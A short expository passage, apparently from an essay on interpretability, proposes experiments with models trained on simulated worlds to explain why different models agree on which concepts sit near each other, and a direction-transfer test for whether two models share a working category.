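Training models from scratch on simulated worlds could separate the three explanations. Researchers would decide which objects occur together in each world, then have writers describe it under different conventions. For example, one group might always mention owls with scholars, although the two never meet. The researchers would then train pairs of models that differ in only one respect: the world, the writing conventions or the architecture. They would give every model different random starting weights and compare neighbours using Gröger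 and colleagues' correction. Whichever difference reduced agreement most would be the best explanation for that agreement. A model trained only on images of the world would provide a further check, because it should not place owls near scholars.

Two models could agree perfectly about neighbours and still use their categories differently. Researchers could test for this by finding a direction that changes one model's answers, translating it into the second model's space and adding it there. If the second model's answers changed in the same way, the two would share a working category, whether or not anyone had a name for it.
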